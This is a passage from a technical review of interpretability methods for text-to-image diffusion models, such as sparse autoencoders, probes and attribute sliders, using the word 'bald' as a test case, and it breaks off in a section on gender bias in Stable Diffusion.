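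Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in a single step. They switched off the eleven U-Net blocks that contain cross-attention, one at a time, and chose the four that affected the image most. For each of the four, they trained an autoencoder with 5,120 features on what the block adds to each region's vector. The 1.5 million prompts, with 256 regions per image, gave them 384 million training vectors per block. In their best autoencoders, 160 features could be active at once.

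They named features automatically in only one of the four blocks, the one that mainly affects composition. To caption each feature, they gave GPT-4o images that didn't activate it, images that activated it to increasing degrees, and the images that activated it most, including some copies with the inactive areas hidden. The captions ranged from the specific "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" to the vague "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". In the other three blocks, the features had subtler effects and the captions weren't good enough to use.

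Surkov and colleagues then tested the features in this block in three ways:

- **Whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another.** They sampled images from the top 5% for each feature and compared them using CLIP. The average similarity was 0.76. It was 0.65 for the network's own units, 0.66 for the best set of PCA components, and 0.57 for random images.
- **Whether the caption predicts when the feature is active.** For each feature, they generated images from the 100 prompts closest to its caption. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for random prompts. It covered more than 30% of the picture in only 27% of them.
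- **Whether the feature produces what its caption describes.** They gave the model an empty prompt and switched on one feature alone. The resulting images had a CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the caption. Random images scored 0.12, and images generated from the caption itself scored 0.25.

The third test is the strongest, because it uses images that GPT-4o hadn't seen when it wrote the captions. If the 60% in the second test applied to a feature captioned "bald heads", the feature would be inactive in two out of five images from prompts about bald heads. The caption could be wrong, other features could represent some of the heads, or the image model could have failed to draw them.

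To measure the effect of editing, the researchers generated pairs of images from the same seed and similar prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". While the model generated the bunny image, they added the features most typical of the pig and subtracted the bunny's features. A good edit should make the image match the pig prompt better, as measured by CLIP, without changing the bunny picture more than necessary, as measured by LPIPS. They tested 296 pairs in nine categories, including changes of colour, material and pose.

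Sparse features worked better than the network's own units in every category except deleting objects. They also beat a baseline that adds the pig's entire activity and subtracts the bunny's without using an autoencoder. But Surkov and colleagues call this baseline "highly effective", and their own results came closer to the baseline's as they transferred more features. Unlike the baseline, the autoencoder can transfer only part of the difference between the two images. Neither method shows that the model itself divides the difference that way.

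The blocks also seemed to have different roles. Edits to colour, material, background and style mostly used features from the last of the four blocks, and the other edits mostly used features from the block before it. Features in these two blocks mainly changed the areas where they were active. Features in the composition block changed the rest of the picture almost as much as the areas where they were active, so turning one up at the top of a man's head could also change his clothes or the room.

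### What can change at each stage of denoising

Researchers can see when a concept takes effect only in a model that draws in several steps. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps. They chose three blocks in and around the narrowest part of the U-Net and trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 could be active at once.

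They named features by location instead of asking a language model to describe them. Other models outlined and named every object in images from 40,000 prompts. A feature received an object's name if the area where the feature was active matched the object's outline with an intersection over union above 0.5. One feature received the names "field", "grass", "lawn" and "golf course". This approach is easy to check, but it suits objects better than adjectives. A feature for bare scalp would cover too little of a man to match his outline, so it might get no name.

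With these names and only the features from the first step, they guessed where each object in the prompt would appear in the finished picture. The guesses matched the final objects with a score of about 0.26, even though the model's own prediction at that step showed nothing recognisable. The score rose by the middle step and then levelled off.

They then intervened at the narrowest block. In one test, they tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a banana, to one quarter of the picture by turning up its features there and turning them down elsewhere. In another, they turned up a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes everywhere in 1,000 images. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the words associated with the feature.

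| Stage | Object in the intended quarter | Style similarity increased | Average increase | Change in the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

By chance, the object would land in the correct quarter 25% of the time. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that edits can change layout early in generation, style in the middle, and only fine texture late. In the middle stage, an attempt to move a large book to the top left instead turned a teacup there into a book. Early style edits rearranged the whole scene without giving it the intended style.

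The layout results agree with the evidence from attention maps that the composition is settled early. The exact success rates are less certain, because the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. These settings aren't directly comparable, since the method multiplies them by the features' local activity, but a stronger edit in the middle might have moved more objects. The middle edits were still strong enough to distort the pictures.

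The evidence that style can't change early is weaker. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step, partly by looking at the images that activated them most. Features from different autoencoders don't correspond to one another, so for the other stages they picked the features with the most similar names. The early "cartoon" feature might therefore have failed to change the style because it never represented cartoons. They varied its strength widely, so the wrong strength probably didn't cause the failure.

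A feature's effect could depend as much on the block as on the step. Surkov and colleagues saw a similar order within a single step of SDXL Turbo, where composition came before colour and style as the image passed through the blocks. When they used their features in the ordinary SDXL model over many steps, those from the style block began to take effect later than those from the composition block. They also found that the narrowest block had little effect on the image, and this is the only block that Tinaz and colleagues edited.

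None of these experiments shows when during generation baldness could be changed. Removing a man's hair changes the outline of his head, which might have to happen early, and the texture of his scalp, which might still be adjustable later. Turning up one feature throughout generation would not separate these two effects.

### Starting from the concept

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, reverses the usual procedure by starting with a concept and searching for its features. The method uses the autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues trained. It generates images of the concept, has another model outline it, and gives feature $i$ the score

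$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(\text{concept})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{concept})}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{others})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{others})}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activity inside the outlines. If a feature made up 6% of the activity on bald heads and 1% on other objects, its score would be 0.05. Baker then trains simple classifiers to tell regions inside the outline from regions outside it. The search looks for the smallest set of top-scoring features that gives at least 95% of the accuracy of a classifier with access to all of them, up to a limit of 64 features.

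For "bald", this could easily find the wrong features. The regions outside the outline would mostly be clothes and background, so features for skin or heads in general would distinguish the inside from the outside well. To find features for baldness, the comparison would have to be with heads that have hair. A classifier also shows only that the features carry information about the concept. Baker therefore tests the same features on generated images, both by removing the concept and by adding it to pictures of something else. Testing on images matters because later blocks and the prompt can restore a concept after one block has lost it. Baker notes that one earlier method was scored only on removal and another only on insertion.

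In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) choose the concepts before training. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of attributes such as "blond hair", "blue eyes" and "on horseback". Each attribute has its own block of ten learned numbers, which is active only when the prompt contains that attribute. A decoder learns to rebuild the prompt's T5 encoding, which has about 1.3 million numbers, from the active blocks.

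Because an attribute's ten numbers are the same in every prompt, the decoder always turns them into the same vector $v_k$. The reconstruction is therefore just a sum with one fixed vector for each attribute in the set $S$ of those that the prompt contains:

$$\hat x=\sum_{k\in S}v_k$$

Changing brown hair to blond means replacing one of these vectors with another. The method is very close to an ordinary linear regression of the encodings on the words in the prompts, so it would return a vector for "bald" even if the encoder didn't represent baldness as a single direction.

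The edits still worked on new combinations. El Harzli and colleagues changed brown hair to blond in scenes where the training prompts had never paired blond hair with blue eyes. The hair changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes alter other parts of the image. Without a measure of those other changes, the result shows that the vector affects hair colour but can't establish that it represents only hair colour.

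### From an active feature to a word's meaning

Suppose an autoencoder has a feature that is active whenever a prompt contains "bald", and its top images all show bald men. The feature may still not represent the word's meaning, because the top images are a small and unusual sample. Surkov and colleagues looked at the most active features for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. One feature was active on the tuxedo, but its top images seemed to show costumed characters at festive events. Another was active on strings of lights, and its top images showed party decorations in general. Similarly, a feature that is active on a bald man's head could represent studio portraits or older men.

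Researchers also choose how many features an autoencoder has. One with few features might use a single feature for everything hairless, while a larger one might have separate features for shaved heads, receding hairlines and babies. Kim and Ghadiyaram removed nudity about equally well with 3,072 features (0.36% of images still contained it) and with 49,152 (0.53%), so success at steering doesn't show which division is right. Tinaz and colleagues often found several features active on the same object, such as the food in a bowl. They suggest that one might represent food and another roundness.

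Some features may exist only because of the training method. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active in one corner or along one edge, whatever the image showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features. With 20 active features, their autoencoders accounted for only 45% to 65% of the variation in the prompted activity, depending on the block and the step. Part of a word's effect could be in the remainder, which the features don't capture.

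Steering resolves some of these doubts, since a feature that changes the hairline must have some connection with hair. But negative prompts and transferring whole activity patterns can also steer images, without sparse features. Tests of a particular feature should therefore compare it with equally large changes in other directions. The 25% baseline for moving objects doesn't provide this comparison, because it is the success rate expected if the object landed in a random quarter of the image, rather than the rate from turning up a random feature.

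Olson and colleagues compared their features with random directions, though in DINOv2, a network that encodes photographs. They counted how many features responded to nearly all members of one category, such as whales or warships, and to little else. Of 491,520 learned features, 479 met this standard, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's 61,440 original units. Learned features therefore matched human categories far more often than random directions did, but only about one in a thousand matched this closely.

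A stricter control would train the same autoencoder on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights, but none of the comparisons above does this. Even in an untrained text encoder, "bald" would have its own random embedding, so an autoencoder could learn a feature that is active only for that word, even though the encoder had learned nothing about hair. A feature that is active for "bald" in the trained encoder could likewise indicate only that the word is in the prompt.

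## Predicting human descriptions from the model's internal activity

In probing, researchers collect descriptions from people, then train probes to predict those descriptions from the model's internal activity. With a sparse autoencoder, they instead name features after finding them. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) used probing on 1,000 nouns in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*. They concluded that the human-like content of the model's activity comes from the text encoder, and that the denoising network only turns it into a picture.

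### How the probes work

All the nouns name concrete things, such as "bear". Crowd workers rated each noun on 229 attributes from 1 to 5, and the dataset gives the median of at least three ratings. Most attributes are questions, such as "Is it dangerous?" or "Do you love it?", and the closest to baldness is "Is it hairy?". The ratings come from brain research, where Toneva, Stretcu and colleagues (2020) used them to predict people's brain activity. Their paper, *Modeling Task Effects on Meaning Representation in the Brain*, describes the scale as running from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

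Braunstein and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion each noun by itself as a prompt. They recorded the output of each of the text encoder's 12 layers. They also recorded the U-Net's activity at its narrowest point (the bottleneck) and at its output, at each of 50 denoising steps and for 50 images per noun. For each attribute at each of these points, they trained a separate probe to predict the rating $\hat y$ from the recorded vector $x$:

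$$\hat y=x^{T}\beta+c$$

The probes are ridge regressions. Training chooses the weights $\beta$ and the constant $c$ that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\alpha\,\beta^{T}\beta$$

Here $y_i$ is the real rating of noun $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Before training, the researchers used PCA to shorten the vectors. They searched for the best length separately for each part of the model, trying 80 to 160 numbers for the text encoder, 600 to 1,100 for the bottleneck, and 1,550 to 1,950 for the output.

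The researchers divided the nouns into five groups of 200 and tested probes on each group after training them on the other 800 nouns, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the ratings of particular nouns. They also shuffled the real ratings 2,500 times and counted how often a probe's predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones. At the end of denoising, 99.74% of the probes passed the usual significance test, meaning that this happened in fewer than 5% of the shuffles. There were 1,145 probes, one for each of 229 attributes in each of the five groups, and all but three passed. But a probe can pass this test with poor predictions, as long as they are better than chance.

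At the text encoder's output, four attributes failed the test for at least one group of nouns. Three of them ("Is it a person?", "Is it a specific gender?" and "Does it have feathers?") had the same rating for most nouns, which left little to predict. Ratings for the fourth, "Is it dense?", varied more. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that density is hard to predict because it depends on both weight and size, and because captions may rarely mention it.

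### Why they credit the text encoder

The main evidence is a comparison of average errors. The error was lowest at the text encoder's last layer, and significantly lower there than at either part of the U-Net at any of the 50 steps. The error at the bottleneck stayed nearly constant and was always below the error at the output, which rose during the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues suspect that the error is lower at the bottleneck because cross-attention supplies the text again just before it. They describe the denoising process as a "visual decoder" that doesn't learn semantics itself.

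The comparison does show that these ratings are easiest to predict from the text encoding. But the ratings describe nouns, not pictures, which puts the U-Net at a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate "car" 2 for "Is it red?", and that 10 of the model's 50 cars are red. A probe that correctly detected the colour in every picture would predict 5 for the red cars and 1 for the others. Its root mean squared error, the measure used in the study, would be

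$$\sqrt{\frac{10\,(5-2)^2+40\,(1-2)^2}{50}}\approx1.6$$

The text encoding is the same for all 50 pictures, so a probe on it could predict 2 every time and have no error. The U-Net's probe would score worse even though it had correctly identified every car's colour. Braunstein and colleagues plan to collect ratings of images, which would allow a fairer test.

The probes' simplicity may also put the U-Net's output at a disadvantage. A bear can appear on the left of one picture and on the right of another, so its fur affects different numbers in the grid. A linear probe gives each number a fixed weight, so it can't adjust to where the fur is. A higher error could therefore mean that the output contains the information in a form that a linear probe can't easily use.

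The denoising network gets information about which noun was in the prompt only from the text encoding, so it cannot have more of that information than the text encoder does. It can add information about what things look like. To draw a bear, it must have learned how fur looks, but a probe that predicts a rating of "bear" does not test this.

### Differences between groups of attributes

Braunstein and colleagues found that the error was higher for what they call spatial attributes, such as "Does it have corners?", than for the rest at every point they examined. They had expected an image generator to represent physical attributes especially well. Attributes of living things, such as "Can it bite or sting?", had below-average error throughout. Size attributes had below-average error at the bottleneck and above-average error at the output.

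It's hard to say what these differences mean, because an attribute whose ratings hardly vary has a small error even if the probe has learned nothing about it. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a fairer measure for language models. It compares a probe's error with the average error of probes trained on shuffled targets:

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

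Suppose, for illustration, that the probe for "Does it have paws?" has an error of 0.4 on the real ratings and 0.5 on shuffled ones, while the probe for "Is it colorful?" has errors of 0.8 and 1.4. The paws probe has half the error of the colour probe, but its error is only 20% lower than chance, compared with 43% for the colour probe. Many attributes of living things, such as paws and tails, don't apply to most objects, so the low error for these attributes may be partly due to how little their ratings vary.

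A group of nine "perceptual" attributes had a higher error than average at every point. The group includes "verticality" and "left-diagonalness", which are hard to judge from the word "bear" alone, so the higher error may be due more to the attributes than to the model.

Braunstein and colleagues also examined which attributes are related. They counted two attributes as related in the model if their probes' weights were unusually similar or unusually opposed, and they applied the same rule to people's ratings.

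| Part of the model | Related only in the probes | Related only in people's ratings | Probes and people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

They take this as further evidence for the text encoder, because its probes separate many attributes that are linked in people's ratings. But if the aim is to find the most human-like representation, the last column is evidence for the U-Net's output instead.

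Probe length could also explain part of the pattern. The typical cosine between two random vectors is about one divided by the square root of how many numbers each contains, or roughly 0.09 for 120 numbers and 0.02 for 1,750. A small similarity is therefore more likely to count as unusual when the probes are longer. The share of pairs related only in the probes rises with probe length.

### From readable to used

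A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains enough information to predict a rating. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warn that part of this success may come from the probe itself. They recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task, a difference they call selectivity. Braunstein and colleagues shuffled the ratings but didn't retrain the probes, so they didn't measure selectivity. The omission matters less here than in other studies, because no probe could predict a random rating for a noun it had never seen.

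A more serious possibility is that the probes detect only a noun's category. A probe that has learned that dogs and horses are hairy could give "bear" a high rating from any vector that marks it as a mammal. *Semantic projection* (2018) recovers human ratings from word embeddings learned from text alone. People rated items within a single category on one feature at a time, so identifying the category wouldn't help predict the ratings. Braunstein and colleagues don't run this stricter test. They also don't compare CLIP with a model trained only on text, which would show whether CLIP's training on images made the ratings easier to predict. Nor do they test an untrained denoising network, whose cross-attention might pass on enough information about the noun for a probe to succeed.

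None of these controls would show whether the model uses the information. That takes an intervention, such as the one in *From Edges to Depth* (2026), which studies how a network that processes photographs represents depth. It removes the probe's direction $\hat w$ (its weights, rescaled to length one) from the network's activity $h$:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

In an invented example, the probe for "Is it hairy?" has the weights (0.6, 0.8) and the constant 1, and the vector for "bear" is (5, 0). The predicted rating is 0.6 × 5 + 1 = 4. Removing the probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8), changes the vector to (3.2, −2.4), and the prediction falls to 1. If Stable Diffusion still drew furry bears from the edited encoding, it didn't need that direction to draw fur. If the fur disappeared, researchers would have to check that the bear was otherwise unchanged, because the direction might also separate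 animals from furniture. *From Edges to Depth* repeats the removal with ten random directions to test whether the probe's direction matters more than those. Braunstein and colleagues didn't change anything inside the model, so their study can't show which of the 229 attributes affect the picture.

Causal tracing, which changes the model's activity, only partly supports their conclusion. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found a single decisive layer in the text encoder, which shows that the encoder matters. But *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found such a layer only in models with a single CLIP text encoder, and not in SDXL. It also found that knowledge about visual attributes is spread through the U-Net in every model tested except DeepFloyd.

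Braunstein and colleagues make the stronger claim that a significant result implies "a meaningful understanding" of the attribute. One-word prompts are a weak test of this, because "bear" usually implies a typical bear. A prompt such as "a hairless bear" would be more informative. If the model represented hairiness separately, the prediction for "Is it hairy?" should fall while the one for "Is it dangerous?" stayed about the same.

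### What the denoising network adds

Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, found human-like structure in the U-Net even without a prompt. They used 4.7 million answers in which people had picked the odd one out of three photographs. They passed the same photographs through Stable Diffusion and picked the odd one out by comparing the U-Net's activity for each. Guessing would match people's answers 33.3% of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because people disagree with one another.

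In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the U-Net's best layer, given only the pictures, agreed with people 45.3% of the time, about as often as CLIP's encodings of the objects' names (44.3%). In version 2.1, CLIP's encodings did better, with 48.5% compared with 43.3% for the U-Net. The U-Net was trained with CLIP's encodings, so these results don't show that it could have learned this structure without CLIP. Linhardt and colleagues also tried adding the object's name as a prompt, which helped most when the photographs were very noisy.

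They also found the best agreement in the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid again, rather than at the bottleneck. Braunstein and colleagues didn't probe those intermediate layers, so they may have missed the part of the U-Net where the ratings are easiest to predict. In version 1.5, though, agreement at the bottleneck was almost as high.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that the denoising network contributes something of its own. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion's first version to predict which parts of a picture belonged to the main object and how far away each part was. Other models supplied the correct answers for 617 generated images. The Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines match exactly, was 0.85 for the main object after the last of 15 steps. It was 0.84 by step 5, when a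 person could hardly make out the picture. Probes on a network with random weights reached at most 0.30, so the trained network must have learned something that makes the object easy to locate.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. During the first five steps, they adjusted its activity until the probe predicted the object in a new place, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. Over 1,855 attempts, the median overlap (Dice score) between the intended outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object, so the objects tended to move as planned. A similar experiment changed the depth of the scene. They compared these results with making no change and not with equally large changes in random directions, but a random change would be unlikely to move so many objects towards the chosen places.

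The text encoder couldn't have supplied these positions, because its output for "bear" is the same wherever the bear appears in the picture. The ratings that Braunstein and colleagues used couldn't reveal them either, since a noun has the same ratings in every picture.

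## How far the explanations can be trusted, with "bald" as the test case

Chen and colleagues decided where an object should appear, changed the model's activity to match, and measured how often the object moved there. Most other explanations have passed only weaker tests.

| Method | Where it looks | What it produces | Does it change the model's activity? | Do repeated runs agree? | Strongest test it has passed |
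|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heat maps | Cross-attention weights | A map for each word | No | The same seed gives the same map | Masks matched hand-drawn outlines fairly well (mIoU 64.8) |
| Mixes of other words | Token embeddings | 50 weighted words | Yes, by changing one word's weight | 72% to 80% of the top ten words return | The mix reproduced the word's images from new seeds |
| Diffusion Lens | Layers of the text encoder | A picture for each layer | Yes, by skipping the later layers | Four seeds per prompt | Simple prompts came out right at earlier layers than complex ones |
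| Pictures of single tokens | Contextual encodings | A picture for each position | Yes, by blanking or replacing positions | Five seeds per prompt | Replacing a word's encoding cut wrong senses from 94% to 14% |
| Attention head scores | Queries and keys in each head | A score for each head and concept | Yes, by reversing heads | Scores barely differ between denoising steps | Concepts faded sooner with the top heads reversed first than in three random orders |
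| Sparse autoencoders | Activity in either network | Numbered features | Yes, by turning features up or down | Features from separate autoencoders don't correspond | Early edits put objects in the chosen quarter 80% of the time (chance is 25%) |
| Probes | Activity in either network | A predicted rating or outline | Rarely | Nearly all probes beat chance in five groups of nouns | Changing the activity moved objects towards chosen places |

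The last column mixes two kinds of success: matching an object's outline, which makes a heat map plausible, and moving an object, which shows that some part of the model has an effect. Chefer and colleagues describe their word mixes as "meaningful, robust, and faithful to the model", but human ratings and repeated training can support only the first two claims.

Results are most trustworthy when methods with different weaknesses agree. Pictures of single tokens, the relevance scores from B-cos networks and edits to the end marker all suggest that CLIP passes a word's information to later positions. Attention maps, sparse features and probes all suggest that the model determines the layout early. These findings would probably hold even if any one method proved unreliable.

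Other results seem to conflict because researchers use "represent" in different ways. A probe by He and colleagues could predict an object's usual colour from its token embedding, before the text encoder had processed anything. Toker and colleagues could generate correctly coloured objects only from much later layers. Both results can be right, because a probe can detect information long before the denoising network can use it to draw. Bae and colleagues and Park and colleagues seem to disagree about whether attention weights decide only where features go, and their findings are harder to reconcile.

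Many of these studies also use CLIP to decide whether an image shows a concept, and Stable Diffusion 1.x gets its text vectors from a CLIP encoder. If CLIP associated "bald" with wrinkles, the model might draw wrinkled men, and CLIP might score them highly for baldness because of the wrinkles. Agreement between two such studies would then be weak evidence that the model links "bald" to a lack of hair.

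### Older disputes over convincing explanations

In 2019, language-model researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation*, by Jain and Wallace, examined networks that classified texts or answered questions about them. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it. Jain and Wallace could also substitute very different weights and get almost the same answer. For example, a network that judged a film review while attending to "terrible" might have reached the same verdict while attending to "the". This can happen because the network's encoding of each word already contains information about neighbouring words, just as CLIP's encoding of "man" in "a bald man" contains information about "bald".

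In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text without changing the rest of the network, which doesn't show that a trained network would ever use such weights. They then trained whole networks to give the same answers with different attention weights, and found that how much the weights could differ depended on the task. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

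The evidence that attention weights matter is stronger for image generators, because Hertz and colleagues changed pictures by changing the weights. But it is still unclear whether a word has only one valid attention map, since Park and colleagues got two different maps for "mouse" from two sets of attention heads.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and drew the heat maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same maps. Those maps mostly traced edges in the photograph, so they looked sensible but couldn't explain what the classifier had learned.

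The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained them on language models with random weights. The resulting features received automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. This is another reason to check any feature for "bald" against an untrained text encoder, as Chen and colleagues checked their probes against a random network.

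The best-known case of reading too much into an image generator's output involves DALL-E 2, which often drew gibberish when a prompt asked for written text. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used some of this gibberish as new prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds and another string produced insects, so they proposed that the model had a hidden vocabulary.

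Critics soon found simpler explanations. Benjamin Hilton reported on Twitter that the supposed meanings often changed when he added other words to the prompt. Others noticed that the tokenizer would split "Apoploe" into pieces that also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) deliberately created nonsense words that worked as prompts, for example by combining parts of the words for the same thing in several languages.

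Daras and Dimakis were right that the string could produce birds, but they mistakenly inferred a stable meaning from a few prompts. The same mistake is possible with a real word. Even if "a photo of a bald man" reliably produces a hairless man, "bald" could still have a different effect in another sentence.

### Published evidence on "bald"

No published study seems to examine how Stable Diffusion represents "bald", but the word appears in work on other subjects. *Passive Illustration* (Bertram, 2024), a design thesis, used it in nearly every experiment. Its standard prompt for portraits was "a photo of a young bald man, black t-shirt, white background", and Bertram varied the seed, the sampler, the number of steps and the guidance scale. Low guidance gave flat, pale portraits, higher guidance gave detailed, photographic ones, and very high guidance gave garish colours.

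These portraits show that "bald" works in a range of conditions, but they don't show what the word contributes, because every prompt in each series includes it. In one experiment Bertram increased the weights of "young" and "bald" together, so their effects can't be separated. He also generated statues of a bald man in metal, plywood and polycarbonate, using an extra control network to keep the head in place.

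The accompanying website has a library of pictures of individual tokens, which Bertram rendered with the same settings and without selecting the best results. The library is useful for finding unexpected associations. But an adjective rendered alone lacks the noun it would normally describe, and Bertram notes that the model's interpretation of a prompt can vary from seed to seed. If the picture for "bald" showed an old man, that would be a reason to measure age over many seeds, but it wouldn't by itself show that the token means old age.

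"Bald" is also the German word for "soon". The English translation of the thesis renders some prompts as "a young soon man", apparently because a translation program mistook the English word for the German one. Tokenization depends only on spelling, so both words use the same token. Any German captions in CLIP's training data would have associated that token with contexts unrelated to hair.

### A slider for baldness

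The most direct attempt to control baldness is *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). A slider gradually strengthens or weakens one property of an image. The paper uses a single sparse autoencoder to provide sliders for 52 properties of people, including "bald" and "receding-hairline".

They wrote up to 1,000 prompts for each property and recorded the activity in a late layer of each of SDXL's two text encoders. Joining the two recordings gives 2,048 numbers per token. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 128 can be active at once. To make a person in the image bald, the method adds the features of a description of baldness to the prompt's vectors, using the same formula as Kim and Ghadiyaram.

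For "bald", Ye and colleagues show two examples, one starting from a Vietnamese man with short cropped hair and the other from a Danish man with round glasses. They present the results as realistic and say each man stays recognisable, but they give numerical scores only for "old", "smile" and "makeup". Two examples, both men, can't show how often the slider works, or whether it would make a woman bald without also making her look like a man.

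Their tests do help to answer whether sparse features work better than simply adding the description's own encoding, which Kim and Ghadiyaram left open. Ye and colleagues used a face recognition network to compare each person before and after the edit, and a model that can describe images to grade the edits out of 5. Averaged over the three properties, sparse features scored 0.698 for identity and 4.20 for the edit, while the plain encoding scored 0.502 and 3.99. This suggests that the sparse features removed some unwanted changes. But Ye and colleagues don't report making the two kinds of edit equally strong, so part of the difference could come from their strength.

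The identity score would be a poor test of baldness in any case. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) reports that a face recognition system rates photographs of two different people as less similar when one person is bald and the other isn't. If the same applies to one man before and after an edit, a slider that removed all his hair and changed nothing else would lower the identity score, and could score worse than a slider that left some hair.

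### Directions attached to the noun

An image can change in the way an adjective would change it even when the prompt contains no adjective. In *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024) added a vector to the contextual encoding of a noun:

$$e'_{\text{man}}=e_{\text{man}}+\alpha\,\Delta e$$

Here $\Delta e$ is the direction of the change and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A prompt that mentions a man and a woman has a separate encoding for each, so the method can age one of them and leave the other mostly unchanged. It finds the direction for a property by contrasting prompts that differ in it.

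In an earlier experiment, they learned a direction from a single photograph of a woman with a bird on her finger. They repeatedly added fresh noise to the picture and adjusted $\Delta e$ to help the model restore it. When they applied the direction to "woman" in a new prompt, the woman's lips, eyebrows, make-up and hairdo changed together. The direction had a similar effect on "man", without turning him into a woman.

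A direction learned from one picture of a bald man could include his beard, his age or the lighting. Contrasting many pairs of prompts should remove most accidental features of a single picture, but not features that nearly always accompany the word, because those would appear in every pair.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that the text encoder probably gathers attributes into the encoding of the noun they describe, which agrees with the evidence that CLIP passes information to later words. In "a bald man", much of what makes the man in the image bald might therefore come from the encoding of "man". Their edits show that a noun's encoding can carry an attribute, but not how much of the attribute's usual effect comes from that encoding when the adjective is also in the prompt.

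Sliders for other properties show which side effects to expect. According to *Concept Sliders* (2023), older methods for changing a person's age sometimes changed their sex or race too. The paper reports that a training method designed to keep properties separate significantly reduced the percentage of samples in which sex or race changed.

*CompSlider* (2025) includes an example in which the age slider from *Concept Sliders* gave a man a hat. This side effect is a problem for research on baldness because a hat can hide whether someone is bald. *VIBE* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for collecting slider edits as training data, which kept an edit only if the person's estimated gender stayed the same and, for properties other than age, the estimated age changed by no more than three years.

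### Baldness, sex and age

The word "bald" may also change other properties of an image because they occur with baldness in photographs. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, software classified 4% of the images of white men and 10.5% of those of African-American men in MORPH, a collection of face photographs, as bald. The figures for white and African-American women were 0.1% and 0.2%.

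Suppose a collection had equal numbers of white men and white women and the same rates of baldness. The share of bald people who were men would be

$$\frac{0.5\times0.04}{0.5\times0.04+0.5\times0.001}\approx 0.976$$

A model that reproduced these proportions would draw a man about 98% of the time when asked for "a bald person", even if it didn't treat maleness as part of the meaning of "bald". Asking for "a bald woman" would test whether it does. If the model treats baldness and maleness as separate properties, it should draw a woman with no hair.

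Stable Diffusion wasn't trained on MORPH, and rates of baldness vary greatly between collections. In another set of photographs in the same study, the software classified only 0.4% of men and no women as bald. The rates in Stable Diffusion's training captions could be different again, since people tend to mention baldness only when it seems relevant.

Stable Diffusion also leans towards men before anyone mentions hair. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, wrote sets of three prompts that differed only in "person", "man" or "woman" and generated each set from the same seed. They then measured how similar the neutral version was to the other two. These are their results for 418 sets of prompts from one collection of captions, with five seeds each:

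| Version | Text: neutral and feminine | Text: neutral and masculine | Image: neutral and feminine | Image: neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.794 | 0.808 |
| 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.817 |
| 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.820 |

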